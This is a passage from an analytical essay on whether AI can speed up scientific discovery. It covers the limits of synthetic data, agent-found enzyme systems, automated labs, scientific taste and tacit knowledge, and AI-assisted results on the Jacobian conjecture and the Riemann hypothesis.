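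The standard formal version of this point, which is not in Listgarten's text, is the *data-processing inequality*. Let θ be the coin's true chance of heads, D the real flips and S the simulated ones. The mutual information *I*(θ; D) measures how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about θ. Because the model produced S from D alone, without looking at the coin again,

*I*(θ; S) ≤ *I*(θ; D).

The simulated flips can contain no more information about the coin than the real ones. Combining the two sets does not help either, because the real flips already contain everything the simulated ones could show about the coin.

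Listgarten recounts a story from the computer vision researcher Alyosha Efros. A few times a year, a physician with fewer than 2,000 MRI scans asks him to generate more training data with AI. Efros says he now knows which doctors not to go to.

### Where new information can come in

Listgarten acknowledges that many uses of synthetic data are more sensible than this. She argues that anyone who proposes such a method should be able to explain where the new information comes from, and she discusses several possible sources.

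One is human knowledge, such as a known symmetry. A protein has the same structure whichever way it is turned, so researchers can add rotated copies of known structures to the training data. These synthetic copies teach the model a fact that people already knew. Researchers can get the same result by building the symmetry into the model's design, which shows that the benefit comes from the fact rather than the extra copies.

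Simulators work similarly. A program that calculates how molecules move can generate training data for an AI model that has few real measurements. The new information comes from the laws of physics in the program, and the data will also contain errors from the program's approximations.

A second AI model can also help if it learned from different data or has a different design. In the coin example, a colleague's model based on another 1,000 real flips would improve the estimate, but a copy of the researcher's model would not. Listgarten warns that sufficiently wrong information from the second model can make the first one worse.

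Finally, researchers can filter a model's output with an outside check, by a person or a machine, and train only on what passes. If the model proposes a thousand answers and ten are right, the check supplies the information about which ten.

AlphaFold2 also trained partly on its own predictions, but DeepMind made those predictions from 350,000 real protein sequences whose structures were unknown. Listgarten points out that the procedure therefore still relied on data from nature, and that the technique has limited benefit.

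These exceptions cover most of the ways a careful researcher would use synthetic data. The perpetual motion argument is therefore correct but rather narrow, since it rules out only a closed loop. Listgarten's case depends mostly on the practical claim that in the natural sciences the outside check is usually an experiment, and experiments are slow and expensive.

### Discoveries without new data

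Her argument also leaves open how much scientists can discover in information they already have. For example, 8,051 equals 83 × 97, and anyone who knows the number has, in the sense of the inequality, all the information needed to find those factors. Finding them still takes computation, which for a large enough number could be beyond the capacity of every computer in the world.

A mathematical proof likewise adds no information beyond its axioms, yet proving an important theorem is plainly a discovery. AI's recent results in mathematics do not refute Listgarten, because she did not include mathematics among the sciences and she allows for outside filters such as a program that checks proofs. Checking proofs this way is also fast and takes few resources. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a mathematician can check a proof against formal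 rules, but a biologist has to test a predicted protein function in a lab and a living system.

Biology also has data that nobody has examined closely. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery by AI agents, copies of a model that work through a task largely on their own. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

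One of these systems, found in viruses that infect bacteria, combines an enzyme biologists already knew with a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The array resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Human scientists then showed in the lab that the array produces distinct RNA molecules during infection. As of mid-October 2026, nobody knew what the system does, and there was no evidence that it can edit genes.

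*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, counts against Listgarten's view that data are the main shortage, at least in this part of biology. The paper describes a survey of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Yoon and colleagues write that DNA databases double every four years and that people can no longer look through them closely enough. Ordinary search programs look only for features specified in advance, whereas Claude noticed an odd pattern that nobody had told it to look for. Unlike AlphaFold2, which needed solved structures, Claude did not need thousands of labelled examples of the pattern.

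The work that followed fits her argument much better. The agents could find the array in existing data, but only an experiment could show that it was active in an infected cell, and learning its function will take more experiments. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) quotes a biologist's widely shared objection that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

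Whether the find was new is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already described the system in unpublished work, which he kept in a private Claude account. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He does not allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that Anthropic understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

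Listgarten's question about where the information came from also applies here. If Anthropic is right, the information was in public databases and the agents noticed it. If Mestre is right about human guidance, some of it came from biologists who knew where to look. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin takes a similar view, telling CNN that such systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Outsiders cannot settle this until they can compare Mestre's unpublished work with Anthropic's.

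### More hypotheses than experiments

If experiments are the main constraint, AI should leave scientists with more ideas than they can test. Codreanu and colleagues, a team from Google, Google DeepMind and several universities, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

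Checking AI's work also takes up some of the time AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of that time checking AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than 1.75 hours.

These answers fit Listgarten's prediction but are fairly weak evidence for it. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and nobody counted the hypotheses. A backlog can also grow because AI suggests many poor ideas.

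Discovery can also speed up while the backlog grows. Suppose a lab can test ten hypotheses a month and one is usually right. If AI triples the number of ideas without improving their quality, the lab still makes one discovery a month and its backlog grows. If AI can also pick out the ten most promising ideas, and two are right, the lab makes twice as many discoveries from the same number of experiments. Listgarten expects some of this, since she writes that AI can help scientists decide what to measure.

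Her prediction that chatbots would mainly help with the literature has also held up fairly well. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. But the scientists also often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, which is closer to a scientist's role. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who sign up for a ChatGPT research plan are likely to be enthusiasts.

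### Automated laboratories

Robots could ease the data shortage by running experiments faster and more cheaply. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* shows what AI can do when a laboratory tests its ideas. Claude models designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Over 20% of the designs worked across 15 targets, but the rate ranged from zero to 90% depending on the target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*, two outside labs ran the tests, and Claude had at least one success on 14 of the targets.

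eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40% of a model's designs for one target worked, compared with 3.7% of the designs people had entered in an earlier contest. The contest is an imperfect comparison because its entrants worked at a different time and presumably varied in skill.

Claude did this with little human help after the first prompt, which is more than Listgarten seemed to expect from systems developed from chatbots. But protein binding is a favourable problem by her own standards, because success is easy to define and a lab can measure it. Anthropic also chose mostly targets that researchers had studied extensively, and labs still had to make and test the designs to find out which ones worked.

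Adaptyv Bio, a company whose benchmark supplied some of the targets, wants an AI system to design thousands of molecules, send them to an automated lab and learn from the results. Each round of measurements would bring in new information, so this would not be a perpetual motion machine. The plan is close to Listgarten's call for scientists to "get back to the bench and do more experiments", except that robots would do much of the bench work.

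Such laboratories could still make her conclusion outdated, because her argument depends on data being expensive. If automation cut the cost of an RNA structure by 90%, the $17 billion dataset would cost $1.7 billion, and RNA might then meet all three conditions that made AlphaFold2 possible. Automation on that scale seems some way off for most of biology. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual labs run by AI, told Hall that researchers can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated labs can be prohibitively expensive.

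## Whether discovery needs taste, tacit knowledge and explanation

Even if robots make experiments cheap, someone has to decide which ones to run, get them to work and interpret the results. Some philosophers and sociologists argue that this takes judgement, unwritten skill and explanation, and that AI cannot simply learn these from text.

### Taste

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in a 1973 lecture that scientists cannot choose between theories by following rules. He listed five qualities they look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists can accept all five and still disagree, because the qualities are vague and often conflict. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves round the Sun was at first no more accurate than the older theory, and it contradicted the accepted physics. It gave a simpler account of why planets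 sometimes seem to move backwards, but its calculations were no easier. Astronomers had to decide how much each of these things mattered.

Kuhn thought it was useful for scientists to disagree about theories, because if they all chose by the same formula, they would all switch theories at the same moment or not at all. Choosing a problem takes even more judgement, since nobody yet has the results that would show whether it was worth the effort. People call this judgement about which problems, ideas and results are worth pursuing *taste* in science.

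Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge AI-generated hypotheses. They used a model to extract the puzzle behind each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then gave 26 LLMs the puzzles and their background, without the preprints' own hypotheses, and asked for new ones. They sent scientists five of the new hypotheses based on their own preprint, to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

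Models that answer without reasoning through a problem first proposed hypotheses much like one another's. Reasoning models covered a wider range, though the data did not show whether it was wider or narrower than the human range. Every model proposed fewer *null hypotheses* than the scientists did. A null hypothesis claims that something has no effect, for example that a supplement does not improve sleep. Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose them because scientists rarely publish them. This is a weakness in what models propose unprompted, and a scientist who wants null hypotheses can ask for them.

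The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the ratings. Given two hypotheses rated by the same biologist, it picked the one the biologist found more novel 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best off-the-shelf model for predicting human preferences scored 49% on novelty, and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research scored 43%. These competing models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Bao and colleagues also compare their model with conference reviewers, who agree about 61% of the time on which of two papers is better. Although judging papers is a different task, this suggests that human taste is not very consistent either.

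Predicting ratings is only part of having taste. The scientists were judging ideas that nobody had tested, so a model could match their opinions perfectly and still pick ideas that fail. It would also learn their biases: they rated ideas that resembled their own as more probable, and their willingness to adopt an idea depended more on its probability than on its novelty. A model trained on the ratings of sixteenth-century astronomers would probably have given Copernicus's theory a low rating. Bao and colleagues similarly think that a model can learn a field's current taste, but that it is harder to capture how a community changes its mind about what counts as a good idea.

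Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, judged AI research proposals against what researchers went on to do instead of what they said. They gave LLM agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with the papers people published in 2026. On the study's scale, the human papers matched one another's ideas by only about 12%. The AI proposals matched them by roughly 2%, which is 18% of the human level. The proposals often shared a problem with a human paper but seldom a concrete approach.

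A proposal could also match no human paper because it was ahead of the field. To check, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without telling them which were which, and the proposals that matched no human paper did worst. Several of the six models were lightweight, so the best models' proposals may show better taste. The matching score is also a strange standard for originality because it rewards doing what other researchers do.

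AI's best-known discoveries of 2026 do not show much taste, because people had chosen the problems long before. But in the search that found the CRISPR-like enzyme system, agents themselves decided which odd patterns were worth reporting, though how much people guided them is disputed.

Lisa Messeri objects to the word "taste." On the March 2026 Data & Society panel, she described an interview in which a co-founder of Anthropic said the company now looks for programmers with the best taste. When pressed, he said he meant something like experience. Messeri found it offensive to reduce hard-earned expertise to a gut feeling, and she thinks companies use the word to avoid saying which parts of expertise their products lack. She is right that a vague word can be used this way, but taste in Kuhn's sense is a form of expertise, since scientists acquire it through years of training. Studies like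 the two above can measure at least some of it.

### Tacit knowledge

Bao and colleagues mention that scientists pass on lists of dead ends within their laboratories and never publish them. This is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but haven't put into words, sometimes because they can't. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." In one of his examples, a cyclist stays up by steering into each fall, along a curve that depends on her speed and how far she is leaning. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

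The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could write down but have not, perhaps because they do not realise that others lack it. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part. An example is knowing how to cycle in a particular city's traffic.

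Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate relational tacit knowledge with an early gas laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short enough for the laser to work, because a long lead has too much inductance (it resists sudden changes in current). Some people built working lasers before they understood this. A model trained only on the early diagrams would presumably have put the capacitor on the bench too.

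Collins also distinguishes *contributory expertise*, the ability to do something, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about it with understanding. He has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and can discuss their work with them, though he does not do it himself.

Nicole Nelson, who studies automated laboratories at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave an example on the panel of how automation changes the expertise a laboratory needs. A biologist who draws liquid into a pipette by hand can hear when she has sucked up a bubble. When a robot does the pipetting, someone instead looks at a graph of the pressure in the line, which has an odd shape if there is a bubble because air, unlike liquid, compresses. Many people can learn to read the graph without ever having pipetted by hand.

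Someone had to know that bubbles ruin experiments, but the robot did not need to learn to hear them as the biologist does, because engineers found another way to detect them. Somatic knowledge may therefore be less of an obstacle to AI than it seems, at least where a sensor can do the same job.

### Collins's argument about the frontier

Collins's main argument is about collective knowledge. He once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One thought it looked professional, but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and it looked like one more attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another in small groups that LLMs cannot join.

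Some of these reasons seem easier to automate than Collins and Thorne allow. A program can look up a journal, an author's record and a pattern of citations. Deciding when to make an exception is harder, and the physicists knew they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein. Researchers could test whether a model can make that decision by giving it a mixture of fringe papers and unorthodox papers that later proved right, all written after its training ended, and asking which deserve attention.

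In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins accepts that AI can make real discoveries in what he calls *hypernormal* science, where scientists agree about what exists and how to study it, and progress means solving more puzzles of a known kind. His main example is molecular biology, which he compares to chess. Elsewhere, scientists still have to agree on what counts as data. In the 1980s people said that the program BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but its data already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations to trust. According to the magazine's introduction to the article, Collins believes that scientists facing unforeseen problems have to invent new language together, and that AI cannot do this without being involved with them.

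The division between closed and open problems fits the record fairly well, since AI's largest successes have been in mathematics and molecular biology. But Collins and Thorne also make the stronger claim that LLMs seem to get cleverer because people write more for them to learn from, not because they reason better. That is hard to believe after 2026, because nobody had written down a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture before an AI model found one.

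The barrier around expert groups may also be temporary. Nelson said on the panel that scientists are now being encouraged to spell out their tacit knowledge in machine-readable form, partly because they fear being left behind. She worries that technology companies will gain the most. Collins and Thorne reply in effect that science keeps producing new relational knowledge, so some of it will always be unwritten. That is a reason to expect AI to lag behind the experts, but the lag could be short if a model had access to their meetings. Collins and Thorne can imagine this, though they say the model would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

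Some AI researchers accept that science is social and want to build the social part too. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose markets and reputation systems for dividing credit and laboratory time among AI agents and human scientists. These systems might manage resources well, but would not by themselves give agents the shared judgement Collins describes.

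### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested a direct test in which researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported his suggestion in October 2026.

*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that LLMs are good at finding patterns and deducing consequences, but cannot make the leap to a new principle that explains a surprising fact. Einstein made such leaps by imagining physical situations, such as what a person in free fall would feel.

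Success would be strong evidence against both this paper and Collins, because the model would have learned from documents without talking to any physicists. But the date makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had the idea about free fall in 1907, and in 1911 he published a paper predicting that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had also worked out most of the geometry he needed. A model trained on what people knew in 1904 would face a harder and more revealing test.

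Failure would be less informative. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern LLMs learn from, so the model might be too weak. Researchers would also have to make sure their questions didn't hint at the answer.

### Explanation and understanding

If AI makes a discovery, whether anyone understands it depends partly on what understanding is. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in "No understanding without explanation" (2013) that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. On this view, a scientist with an accurate model she cannot explain can make useful predictions but does not understand the phenomenon.

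Emily Sullivan disagrees in "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022). Sullivan argues that understanding is limited more by a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world than by the model being *epistemically opaque*, meaning that its users cannot follow or check its steps. A neural network that detects skin cancer can add to doctors' understanding even though nobody can follow all its calculations, because doctors have good evidence that the look of a mole is related to disease. Another network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs, and its makers suggested that hormones in the womb were the reason. There was much less evidence for that connection, so the model explained little, however accurate it was. Checking the connection would also guard against the prediction–explanation fallacy, illustrated by the example of quinine sales and fever.

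In a 2022 article, Mario Krenn and colleagues described three ways AI could contribute to understanding. It can act as a microscope that shows people things they could not otherwise observe, or as a source of inspiration for ideas that people then develop. It could also be an *agent of understanding*, which grasps something new itself and explains it to human experts. At the time, they had found no evidence of an AI doing this.

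### The Jacobian counterexample

Mathematics is a good test case because a result can be certain before anyone understands it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which turn each point of a space into another point. If such a map's Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, two points very close together always land in different places. The conjecture stated that this holds for any two points, however far apart they are.

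In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, who checked it by computer, report that, according to the announcement, Akhil Mathew raised the question and work by the AI system Claude Fable led to the answer. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

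(*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with some algebra. For the second point, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The formula does not show why it works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 adjustable coefficients. He then offered an explanation that built on an earlier geometric account.

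It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. If the cubic is (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), the linear factor could have been any of the three brackets, so the product does not determine which pair of polynomials produced it. But if a known pair is changed very slightly, the roots barely move, and it remains clear which one belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. Tao fixes the scale of the two factors and takes a three-dimensional slice of the possible pairs. Surprisingly, one kind of slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

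Tao can prove that last step but writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took another approach in *Jacobian Conjecture* and could account for the terms in the formula but not for their coefficients. Even so, mathematicians learned within about a day that the counterexample comes from a familiar fact about factoring. This is what Krenn and colleagues meant by inspiration, and it gave people much of the explanation that Strevens requires. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations, so AI also played a small part in the explanation.

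### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. It limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no version for people to read. The Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was a joke and the real figure is about 60,000.

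The usual definition of opacity doesn't fit this proof well, because a computer can check every step but no person can follow the whole. In *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (2026), on Springer Nature's Research Communities site, Angjelin Hila calls such proofs the sharpest case of knowledge that people can rely on without understanding it. They also make it hard to extend Sullivan's view to mathematics. The evidence connecting the code to the theorem is nearly as strong as it could be, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026).

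Mathematicians do know the outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits the size of certain sums over primes in long ranges of numbers, which can start as far out as one likes. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push the sums past that limit, so no such zero exists. A known symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

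The hard estimate still needs explaining. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein gives a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements but does not yet prove any of them outright. An AI that could complete such a guide and answer mathematicians' questions about it would come close to being an agent of understanding.

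Mathematicians may also have learned that their existing tools were enough. Tao had said in March that solving such a problem would probably take a new kind of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. Zador, who notes that he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that experts have so far found nothing in the proof that called for either. If he is right, AI has not yet invented the new language that Collins says science needs, but experts can also be wrong about which problems need it.

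De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should be able to understand and share a proof. They are right that most mathematicians want this, but "empty" goes too far. Mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form, and Alpöge's proof covers both. For example, Gary Miller's fast test for prime numbers, devised in 1976, was certain to be right only if the generalised hypothesis held. The proof makes the test certain, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true.

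Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a result first and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a proof and eventually finding the right one. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects digesting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take years.
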